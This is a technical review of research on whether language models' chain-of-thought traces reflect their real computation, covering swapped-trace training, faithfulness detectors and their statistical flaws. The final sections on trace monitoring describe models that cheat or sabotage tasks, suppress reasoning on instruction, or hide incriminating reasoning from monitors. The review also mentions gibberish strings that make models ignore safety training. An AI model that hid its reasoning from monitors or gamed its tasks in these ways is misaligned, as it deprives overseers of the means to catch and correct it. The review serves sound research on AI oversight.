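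Shuffling the first 10 percent of sentences barely lowered accuracy. The two-point gain at 23 operations means little, since two runs of the same true-trace recipe differed by about ten points there. None of the resulting traces passed the checker, because training taught the model to reproduce the shuffled block. The no-trace model could do several operations without writing them down, so the model trained on shuffled traces could have done the opening steps internally and relied on the intact part of the trace for the others. Accuracy fell sharply as the shuffled part grew, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered on longer problems.

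The true-trace model also produced invalid traces, although it had seen only valid ones in training. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent at 15 operations to 31.6 percent (750 of 2,376) at 23. The checker couldn't parse 352 of these, and another 377 contained a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of those 377, the wrong inputs happened to have or produce the right value, and in 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero.

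A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee a valid trace, even after training on only valid traces. But these cases don't show that the model bypassed its trace. A model that followed its trace exactly could still reach the right answer, for example by multiplying a wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common in iGSM, where every quantity is one of only 23 numbers. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure whether the traces are faithful.

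Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether a trace without unnecessary steps is evidence of planning. Models trained on iGSM usually compute only what the question needs, and earlier researchers took this as a sign that the models plan ahead, but the training traces had the same property. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40.2 percent of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 percent for the original model. They also gave the original model the same problems with a question about a different quantity. On 20-operation problems, the share of its correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The model still avoided unnecessary steps most of the time, but some of its apparent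 planning was a habit of computing towards the usual endpoint.

### Why the two studies disagree

On familiar mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 73 points higher than the one trained without traces, and it often did best on unfamiliar mazes. On familiar arithmetic problems it scored 6 points lower than the model trained without traces, and its performance collapsed on longer problems.

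Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made problems harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes have new layouts on a grid of the same size, while the longer arithmetic problems need more sequential steps. A trace about another problem has no place to store the intermediate results of those steps. Meaningless tokens can still give the model room for work it can do in parallel. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which filler tokens did nearly as well as a chain of thought on a parallel task.

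This could explain the results on unfamiliar problems, but not the gap on familiar ones. Much of that gap comes from the models trained without traces, which solved 87.6 percent of the arithmetic problems but only 10.0 percent of the mazes. An arithmetic answer is a single number that often takes only a few operations, while a maze answer is a whole path in which every step must be correct. The small maze model evidently struggled to learn such paths from solutions alone. Swapped traces may have helped by giving it more computation before it answered, or by teaching it something about mazes as it learned to predict A* operations, but the accuracy figures don't show which.

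A further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues shows that the results depend heavily on the starting model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model already trained on general text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Test mazes | No trace | True traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Depth-first | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

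The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models. But the main effect disappeared: swapped traces did worse than no traces on all three kinds of maze, as in the arithmetic study. On depth-first mazes, true traces beat swapped ones by almost 23 points. Swapped traces seem to help when a model can't otherwise learn the task, but that benefit is a poor guide to how they affect models that can.

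### Correct answers with wrong reasoning

A swapped trace is about the wrong problem. A subtler design keeps the question and the correct answer in every training example and changes only whether the reasoning between them is right. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used this design in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, with reading-comprehension questions such as where a man worked while he was also employed by a certain university. A correct trace gives the type of question and the relevant fact, while an incorrect one gives the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but is still followed by the right answer.

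| Questions and model | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Overlapping dates, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Web searches, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably lead to correct answers, but in four of the five rows, correct traces gave the model little or no advantage over no traces. If the model doesn't need a trace for the task, an incorrect trace should do little harm. In the remaining row, where traces helped most, the model did better with correct traces than with incorrect ones.

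The incorrect condition was also partly correct. On the questions about dates, models trained on incorrect traces still retrieved the right fact 57 to 75 percent of the time by the paper's scoring, so those traces could have contained useful information.

For most of the models the study tested, fine-tuning on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the best accuracy on the questions about dates. But when the researchers asked 100 people to rate traces, with 25 people seeing each kind, R1's came last. For helping people understand the model's conclusion, R1's traces scored 3.31 out of 5 and the short correct traces 4.86. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to choosing training data. The R1 traces also differed in length and content, so the comparison doesn't show that being hard to read made them useful for training.

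### What small models can say about large ones

Several of the same researchers argue more broadly, in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), that people shouldn't read these tokens as thoughts or use them to decide whether to trust an answer. They argue that because models learn from human writing, they will produce phrases like "aha" and "wait a minute" whether or not anything in the computation matches. They add that developers often reward only the final answer, so training doesn't directly favor valid traces. They also cite the maze and reading-comprehension experiments, in which models answered well with invalid traces, and a study by members of the same group, in which showing people a trace made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. They recommend checking the answer itself.

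Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that traces improve performance and can sometimes have a readable meaning, but argue that they needn't have one. They also exclude tool calls, which must make sense to an outside program. As a possible explanation, they suggest that a trace works like a learned addition to the prompt:

P(correct | prompt + addition) > P(correct | prompt)

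This inequality can hold even if people can't understand the addition. The paper compares the addition to the strings of gibberish that can make a model ignore its safety training.

One objection is that results from small models trained on swapped traces are weak evidence about large models trained on meaningful text. Using a swapped trace didn't help a small model predict the answer. Large models learn from proofs, worked solutions and arguments in which each step helps to predict the next, so their training rewards using the steps. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, accept that their results don't extend directly to frontier systems. They answer that small models at least allow exact checks, and that if validity fails even with clean data and no incentive to hide anything, nobody should assume that it holds elsewhere.

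That is a good reason to test large models, but we can't predict the result from it. Kambhampati and colleagues call the existing evidence that traces match internal computations circumstantial. Some of the interventions described earlier provide stronger evidence. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed a name in Qwen3-4B's traces, the answer usually changed to the one the new name implied, which would be hard to explain if the trace were only a helpful string.

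Rewarding only the final answer during training could weaken the connection between trace and answer in future models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of reinforcement learning sets no limit on how far a model's language can move from human language. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples does set a limit. In their experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised training when the task was new to them.

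Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift from the human distribution limits the reward a model can earn. Their measure of drift covers the trace and the answer together, so, as they acknowledge, a model that becomes more certain of the right answer drifts even if its traces stay the same. The proof therefore doesn't show that the best models must write unreadable traces. Models may also rely on unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably reduced performance.

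### Training a model to respond to edits

Swapped training data teaches a model to ignore its trace. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, tried to teach the opposite with a method they call Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization. During training, the model writes a trace T for a question X. A second, smaller model makes a trace T′ by breaking a step, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and a checker confirms that T′ is invalid. The training loss is

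L = L_task − λ · D_KL[ p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X) ]

where Y is the answer, L_task rewards the correct answer after the original trace, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Training lowers L, so it pushes the two answer distributions apart.

The researchers then took questions the model answered correctly, broke the trace, and counted how often the answer changed. These are the main results for Llama-2-13B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning:

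| Questions | Answer changes, ordinary | Answer changes, new method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 22.4% | 85.1% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | 25.1% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| Logic | 19.8% | 82.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% |

On biomedical questions, the share of answers that stayed the same after a harmless paraphrase rose from 65.8 to 86.2 percent, so the models had not simply become unstable.

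However, the loss rewards any change in the answer, whether or not the edited trace implies the new answer. Suppose a model is certain of 111 when it reads the original trace for 17 × 6 + 9. The divergence then reduces to −ln p(111 | T′, X), which depends only on how unlikely 111 becomes. If the edited trace implies 121, the loss rewards a switch to 121 no more than a switch to 7.

Suppose a model D works out 111 directly from the question and then checks the trace for errors. It answers 111 if the trace looks sound and 7 if it doesn't. D would score perfectly on broken traces and on paraphrases, although it never uses a step of the trace to calculate anything. Akter and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty prevents shortcuts, but their theorem assumes that the shortcut has no causal connection to the edits, and D's shortcut responds directly to them.

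They tested for gaming by varying the edits used in training. After training with fixed operator swaps, 71.3 percent of answers to the mathematics questions changed, compared with 85.1 percent when a trained model chose the edits. Training on more varied edits evidently makes a model sensitive to a wider range of changes, but a model like D would also pass this test.

One example is more convincing. After an edit, a trace contained "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answered 12, while the newly trained one answered 28, the result of the altered sum. If most of the changed answers were like this one, they would be strong evidence that the model calculates from its trace, but we can't tell from the headline score how many were.

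Another concern is that 72 percent of the edits in mathematics fell in the last 30 percent of the steps, and models are often sensitive to the end of a trace even without special training. When Garcia corrupted the last step, which contained the answer, in 150 commonsense solutions, a small model's accuracy fell from 82 to 29 percent. Corrupting the second-to-last step had no measurable effect. Training on late edits could therefore strengthen a tendency to copy the ending.

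The second term of the loss also penalises a model that notices a broken step and still correctly answers 111, even though noticing such errors is a useful skill.

### Whether trained sensitivity still counts as evidence

If 85 percent of a model's answers change when someone breaks its traces, the answers depend on the text, whatever training the model has had. But training that rewards such changes makes the reason for that dependence less clear. In an ordinary model, a changed answer suggests that the broken step mattered to the calculation. A model with this training may also have learned to change its answer whenever a trace looks wrong. The result also isn't evidence about the model before this training, or about other models that never had it.

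New kinds of edit are a better test than the ones used in training. Akter and colleagues report that answers changed 64 to 76 percent of the time for kinds of edit the model hadn't seen, so the sensitivity generalises to some extent. But D could also detect new kinds of error. Checking whether the model gives the answer that an edited trace implies separates the two explanations more clearly, because D would rarely give that answer.

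A developer could reward the target answer directly. This would be harder to game, because the model has to calculate from the altered step to find that answer. Even then, the model might follow the trace only when the trace disagrees with a direct calculation, which is possible with any successful edit.

Other training methods reward different signs of faithfulness. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes changing the factors that a trace describes as decisive and training the model to behave as the trace implies. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces that help a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, this raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 points on questions with planted cues, but improved predictions on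 more general alterations by only 2 points. The improvement also did not carry over from cues for an answer to cues against one. Testing only the kind of cue used in training would therefore have overestimated how much the traces had improved.

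## How well the tests detect unfaithful traces

To check a faithfulness test, a researcher needs traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Such labels are hard to get because methods for looking inside a model recover only part of the process behind an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two sources of labels. Experts can read and judge traces, or researchers can build tasks in which the model's output reveals what it must have computed. A test can do well on one kind of label and poorly on the other.

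### Labels from human readers

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two specialists in language-model reasoning label more than 1,000 traces. Four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, wrote the traces for questions on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biomedicine. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But these values measure agreement after discussion, so they don't show how closely two people labeling separately would agree.

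The specialists looked for two faults: steps that justify an answer the model had already chosen, and steps that don't really connect the question to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step (24 percent), followed by an argument that dwells on the chosen option and neglects the others (20 percent). Both signs are features of the text, and a trace that skips a step may still be accurate, as when a model does two sums at once and writes down only the second.

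Some of the published examples look doubtful. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, so it never stood for a phrase, and chose the correct option. The specialists labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it's hard to find where it does so. For a question about an ethnic group that loves dancing, their recorded reason is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They may be right about both traces, but they ran no experiment on the model to check. Shen and colleagues accept that the model's true process can't be observed and use visible signs instead.

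They then tested eleven detection methods against the labels. The table shows the main methods' F1 scores, averaged over all 16 combinations of model and subject. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 34 |
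| Removing steps | 36 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Early answering (truncation) | 41 |
| Planted mistakes | 45 |
| Model judge, step by step | 55 |
| Model judge, whole trace | 62 |

Answer tracing and information gain, which use the model's output probabilities, were run only on the two open models. On those models, answer tracing averaged 47 and information gain 38, compared with 40 for random guessing.

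By these figures, grading detects unfaithful traces better than any intervention does. But the whole-trace judge's prompt defines unfaithfulness in nearly the same terms as the specialists' instructions, and both list after-the-fact justifications, gaps and contradictions. The comparison therefore measures how well each method reproduces the two specialists' reading of a text, which favours grading because the judge also works by reading the text.

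### How much a wrong answer explains

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) reanalysed 1,303 of these traces. The answer was wrong in 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces but in only 281 of the 963 faithful ones. Flagging every wrong answer, without reading any traces, would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.70. This method requires the answer key, so it isn't a usable detector, but a real detector should beat it.

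They compared this baseline with several others, including a GPT-4o-mini judge that didn't see the answer key and the benchmark's own step-removal score. For a trace with T steps and final answer a, that score is

score = (1/T) Σ |P(a | trace) − P(a | trace without step i)|

with the sum over all steps i. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the steps, which is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. These are the AUROCs for detecting unfaithful traces:

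| Signal | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Low step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |

The judge's figures cover all 1,303 traces, while the other signals' figures cover 633 traces from the two open models. On those 633, the judge still beat the baseline, with a score of 0.771, and no other signal did. Counting unsupported steps worked no better than counting all steps, and the proportion of unsupported steps did no better than chance.

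The judge did worst on wrong answers, which have most of the unfaithful labels. Its AUROC on these answers was only 0.60 to 0.66 when measured separately for each model. None of the other signals was detectably better than chance on them, although the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

Angdembay and colleagues think the specialists probably knew which answers were correct when they labelled the traces. If so, some of the unfaithful labels may reflect bad reasoning rather than unfaithfulness. The labels have also changed between versions of the benchmark. In the original paper, 185 of 1,183 traces were unfaithful with correct answers, compared with 107 of 1,303 in the later release. The share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers rose from 52 to 69 percent. Given changes of that size, small differences between detectors on this benchmark mean little.

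### Why step removal points the wrong way

An AUROC of 0.349 is worse than guessing, so the step-removal score tends to rank unfaithful traces above faithful ones.

Angdembay and colleagues explain this by a model's ability to rebuild missing steps when it can solve the problem itself. Suppose we remove the step "17 × 6 = 102" from the trace of a model that can easily work out 17 × 6 + 9. The model rebuilds the step, and the probability of 111 falls only from 0.95 to 0.94. Now suppose another model couldn't have found 111 by itself and wrote its trace to fit a hint. It can't rebuild the same step, so the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The step contributes 0.01 to the first model's score and 0.45 to the second's, so the trace that justifies a hint looks more faithful than the one that records a real calculation.

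The averages fit this account. Among traces with correct answers, those labeled faithful averaged 0.230 and those labeled unfaithful averaged 0.405. However, the researchers didn't check whether the models rebuilt the missing steps. Question difficulty could also produce the pattern, if easy questions lead to tidy traces that readers trust and to answers that don't need a trace.

The researchers tried to confirm the result without human labels. They collected problems that a model got wrong on its own but answered correctly when a user suggested the correct answer, and kept the traces that didn't mention the suggestion. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved unaided. Step removal again ranked the traces in the wrong order more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. But a model should be good at rebuilding steps on problems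 it has solved unaided, so this comparison had the same built-in bias, as the researchers acknowledge. Llama also solved 59 percent of the problems it had first got wrong when it tried them again without the suggestion, so the suggestion may not have caused many of the switches to the correct answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports a similar reversal. It compared two models that it had already ranked by how openly their traces acknowledged what influenced them. Removing the trace changed the more faithful model's answers less than the other model's.

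Step removal may still measure reliance well despite these results. If a trace accurately describes a calculation that the model could have done without it, the low score correctly shows that the model didn't need the text, but it isn't evidence that the trace is unfaithful. Treating a high score as evidence of unfaithfulness would also be a mistake, because a model that can't solve a question without its trace will get a high score even when the trace is faithful.

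### Labels from the task

BonaFide, a 2026 benchmark by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, bases its labels on the task instead of readers' judgments. According to Pan and Pan, it uses cases in which a model answers correctly outright or follows a wrong hint. If a model gives an unusual wrong answer that only the hint suggests, that is strong evidence that the hint influenced the answer, and a trace that derives the answer without the hint leaves out the cause. Angdembay and colleagues report that tests based on altering traces scored below chance on these labels.

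In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on both benchmarks. The table shows each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The first column averages the results across the four subjects of FaithCoT-Bench.

| Method | Labels from readers | Labels from tasks (BonaFide) |
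|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.625 | 0.537 |
| Answer tracing | 0.661 | 0.631 |
| Information gain | 0.574 | 0.742 |
| Model judge | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Trained probe on internal values | 0.592 | 0.819 |

Information gain does much better than early answering on one set of labels but worse on the other. The judge does poorly on both, so the advantage of grading in the original study doesn't hold for every judge. The probe's high score on BonaFide is hard to interpret because the probe was trained on labelled examples and could have picked up anything that correlates with the unfaithful label, including the type of task.

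All these figures come from running the text through Qwen3, which wrote none of the FaithCoT-Bench traces. Methods that use a model's probabilities or internal values therefore measured each trace's effect on Qwen3, which may differ from its effect on the model that wrote it. The judge uses only the text, so it doesn't have this problem.

Labels built into a task can also measure the wrong thing. Angdembay and colleagues asked seven models either to solve a mathematics problem or to justify an answer supplied in the prompt. Probes distinguished the two kinds of trace in every model. But probes trained on the traces from Llama and Qwen did no better than chance, averaged over layers, on the human-labelled traces. Probes trained on Llama's hinted traces did slightly better on its human-labelled wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616. A detector that spots models justifying an answer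 on request may miss the traces that human readers call unfaithful.

### Explanations that are wrong by design

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided labelling by changing the facts a model relies on. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they gave two copies of a model different false facts: that Rihanna is a researcher, and that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

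For each pair of explanations, they checked whether a metric gave the faithful one, u, a higher score than the unfaithful one, v:

D = (number of pairs with score(u) > score(v)) / (number of pairs)

A metric that scores at random gets 0.5 if there are no ties. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-hop questions |
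|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Planted mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

CC-SHAP compares the input words that most influenced the answer with those that most influenced the explanation. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. Its advantage over chance was statistically significant in five of its eight tests, but never large. No metric significantly beat chance on the multi-hop questions. On fact-checking, the filler-token metric scored well above chance for Qwen and well below it for Gemma, so a metric that works on one model may mislead on another.

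Some of the failures may come from the set-up. Zaman and Srivastava mostly introduced the false facts by stating them in the prompt. If the prompt already says that Rihanna is a researcher, deleting an explanation that repeats this may change nothing. The same reversal affects step removal. The analogy results are also doubtful, because the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one less than half the time, which suggests that they hadn't adopted the false facts. Most of the explanations were also short texts that the researchers had prepared, rather than traces that the models wrote.

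The formula also counts a tie between the two explanations as a failure, so a metric that returns only yes or no will usually score low. With Qwen on fact-checking, early answering scored 0.03 as a yes-or-no test and 0.75 when it used the change in probability. The yes-or-no version scored low because it rarely separated the two explanations, so its score is not evidence that it rated the unfaithful one higher.

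### Judges and planted errors

A judge's task is easier when the tester plants an error in a sound solution, because the tester then knows which step is wrong. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They replaced one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible but illogical version, then asked three judges whether the new step followed from the earlier ones.

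| Judge | Flags the planted error | Flags the original, correct step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

When the judges had to find the error in the complete solution, they reported an error in 88 to 94 percent of cases but identified the step containing it in only 56 to 68 percent. They also reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of the unaltered solutions. In a third test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps and asked for a completeness score from 0 to 4. The scores still averaged about 3 when 70 percent of the middle steps were missing.

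By the definitions used here, this is a test of validity, because the planted step is wrong regardless of what the model computed, though Mittal and Arike call it a test of faithfulness. The false alarms are more worrying as a result, since validity is what grading should measure best. Current models would probably do better than these three, but testers should still run any judge on untouched traces before relying on what it flags.

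### Scores that follow accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, examined the simplest score that Lanham and colleagues used, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. A high share is meant to indicate unfaithful traces, but a model that can answer correctly without a trace will also score high, because it is right both times.

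Bentham and colleagues repeated the measurement on three families of open models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Some of the small models scored as highly unfaithful because they favoured a particular letter, such as A, whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options and measured how often a model without a trace chose the same letter again. They then divided:

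normalised score = (share of answers unchanged by the trace) / (share of letters unchanged by shuffling)

Across models and question sets, the normalised score rose with accuracy. A straight-line relationship with accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the normalised score (R² = 0.74), but only 2.5% of the variation in the original score (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues conclude that the normalised score mostly reflects accuracy, and they doubt that it measures faithfulness.

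Part of the strong correlation comes from the correction itself. For a model that always answers A, with or without a trace, both shares are 1, so its normalised score is 1. A model that always picks the right option out of four, with or without a trace, follows that option when the shuffle moves it. Its letter therefore stays the same only about a quarter of the time, and its normalised score is about 4. The trace never changes either model's answer, but the accurate model appears about four times as unfaithful. The R² of 0.74 is therefore a good reason to distrust the normalised score, but weak evidence that more accurate models write less faithful traces.

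Under the original score, an unchanged answer may mean only that the question was easy, and no correction for letters can fix this. Comparing models on questions that are equally difficult for them would help, as would reporting each model's accuracy without a trace alongside its score.

### Keeping only the correct answers

Accuracy can also affect a result through the choice of questions. A tester may keep only the questions that a model originally answered correctly, because a correct answer gives a clean starting point for an edit. The result then describes only those questions. Pan and Pan found this practice in one analysis by Arcuschin and colleagues and another by Bogdan and colleagues.

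Let C = 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if not. Let A = 1 if the model responds to the edit as expected, by giving the target answer, and 0 if not. The average of A over all questions is E[A], and its average over the correctly answered ones is E[AC] / E[C]. The difference between them is

gap = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A]
 = (E[AC] − E[A] E[C]) / E[C]
 = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

because E[C] is the probability that the original answer is correct, and E[AC] − E[A]E[C] is the definition of the covariance. The result requires no assumptions about how the model works.

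Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It responds to the edit as expected on 48 of those 60 and on 12 of the other 40. The rate of expected responses is 60 percent over all the questions and 80 percent (48/60) over the correctly answered ones, a gap of 20 points. The formula gives the same gap. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.12, and dividing it by the proportion answered correctly gives 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20.

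On arithmetic tasks, Pan and Pan found that GLM-5.3 responded as expected on 50.7 percent of all the tasks and on 58.1 percent of those it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points (95 percent interval 4.3 to 10.4). These figures imply a rate of about 43 percent on the tasks it had answered wrongly. The gap was 6.0 points for one DeepSeek model and too small to distinguish from zero for another DeepSeek model and an older GLM model. Differences in the number of operations per task account for 43 percent of GLM-5.3's gap, since it did worse on longer tasks both before and after the edit.

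The edits in this study changed a value in the task, and the model received the edited task as a new question. It could respond as expected just by solving that question, whether or not it used a trace. Models that are good at arithmetic will tend to get both versions right, so a positive gap is unsurprising.

For edits to a written trace, the gap could be negative, because a model that can solve the problem unaided is more likely both to be right originally and to correct the edit. Keeping only the correct answers would then make the model seem to rely on its traces less than it does overall. The formula covers both cases, but the GLM-5.3 result doesn't show which way a particular trace-editing study is biased. It is safest to edit every trace and report the rates for correct and wrong answers separately.

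### One score for one trace

These results most weaken the case for calling a particular trace unfaithful because of its score on one test, since even a relatively good detector makes too many mistakes. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.78 might catch 70 percent of unfaithful traces and wrongly flag 30 percent of faithful ones. If 26 percent of traces are unfaithful, as in the later release of FaithCoT-Bench, then out of 1,000 traces it would correctly flag about 182 and wrongly flag about 222, so more than half of the flagged traces would be faithful.

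A detector's score may also be unstable. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, ran detectors on pairs of traces that differed only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as wording. They attribute over 80 percent of the changes in verdict to the random seed. Combining runs with four different seeds worked almost as well as a detector they had designed to be stable.

Mohammad and colleagues also prove that a detector based only on how answers respond to interventions can't distinguish two mechanisms that respond identically, no matter how many runs it uses. The invented models S and C are an example, because their answer distributions matched after the edit.

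These criticisms apply much less to controlled experiments in which the model's answers move to a specific target. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's patching experiment, for example, the result didn't depend on anyone's judgement of which traces were faithful. A general tendency to change answers, or the difficulty of the questions, couldn't easily explain why the answers moved to the target.

Most of the scores in these benchmarks use weaker measures, such as whether the answer changed at all or how much its probability fell, so their poor results are weak evidence about experiments with targets. But the selection gap can still affect these experiments. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only correct answers, so their smaller model's rate may be quite different on the many questions they dropped.

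A tester can also run a controlled experiment on a single trace by sampling many answers before and after editing a step. If the target answer becomes much more likely, as it does for the invented model R, the edited step clearly influenced those answers, but the trace may still be unfaithful.

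## When a displayed trace is weak evidence

Most people who read a trace can't edit it, resample it or look inside the model. They have only the text on the screen, and what they can learn from it depends on the model, the question and how the text was processed before they saw it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue against treating a displayed trace as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought present them as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement over traces is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is also correct, so they would count an accurate record of a mistake as unfaithful.

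In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that traces are incomplete but consider them useful for monitoring. Models that cheat or sabotage a task often write that they are doing so, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

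The two positions are compatible, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. An explanation has to include the real cause of a decision, while a monitor only has to find incriminating remarks often enough to be worth running. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's runs are harmful, that 60 percent of harmful runs contain an incriminating remark, and that 1 percent of harmless runs contain something that looks like one. Finding such a remark raises the probability that a run is harmful from 1 percent to 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0099), or about 38 percent. Finding none lowers it only to 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.9801), or about 0.4 percent.

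The result depends on how often harmful runs contain a visible remark. Several conditions can lower that rate without changing how the traces look.

### The model can answer without the trace

If a model can answer from the question alone, it doesn't have to write down the computation it used. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model needs to think out loud (necessity) from whether it tends to (propensity). A propensity can disappear after a change in training or even an instruction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind report that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

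The argument that some tasks require written reasoning is based on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. Information moves upward through a fixed number of layers, L, and can return to the bottom only as a written token. A chain of dependent operations can therefore span only L layers if the model answers at once, but roughly n × L if it first writes n tokens. When a task needs a chain longer than L layers, some of the reasoning has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that readers might not understand that text, and that a model could write out harmless reasoning while doing the incriminating part internally.

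Whether a task needs the trace depends on how difficult the task is. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons and colleagues showed earlier that sufficiently difficult tasks make the trace necessary to the computation, which forces models to reveal their reasoning. But difficulty is relative to the model, so later models may not need a trace for the same task.

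Frontier models can already solve many problems without a reasoning trace. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, solved 45 percent of 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 91 percent when it could reason first. If it can also solve the first 45 percent with reasoning, then about half of its correct traces are for problems it could have solved without them. Without reasoning, it solved half of the problems that would take a typical entrant in a selective American school competition about 3.5 minutes. This length had been doubling every nine months, a rate that would bring it near nine minutes by late 2026. The model itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the minutes. Anwar and colleagues write that newer gains of this kind, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported in 2026, are already casting doubt on the future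 of trace monitoring.

Anwar and colleagues also used the method of Du and colleagues to find passages that changed the probability of the model's own final answer by more than 0.1. On ethical questions with two possible verdicts, only 15 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's traces contained such a passage. On graduate-level science questions, 42 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's traces did. As before, a low figure doesn't prove that the model could do without its trace, but we would expect one if the model reached many of its ethical verdicts from the prompt alone.

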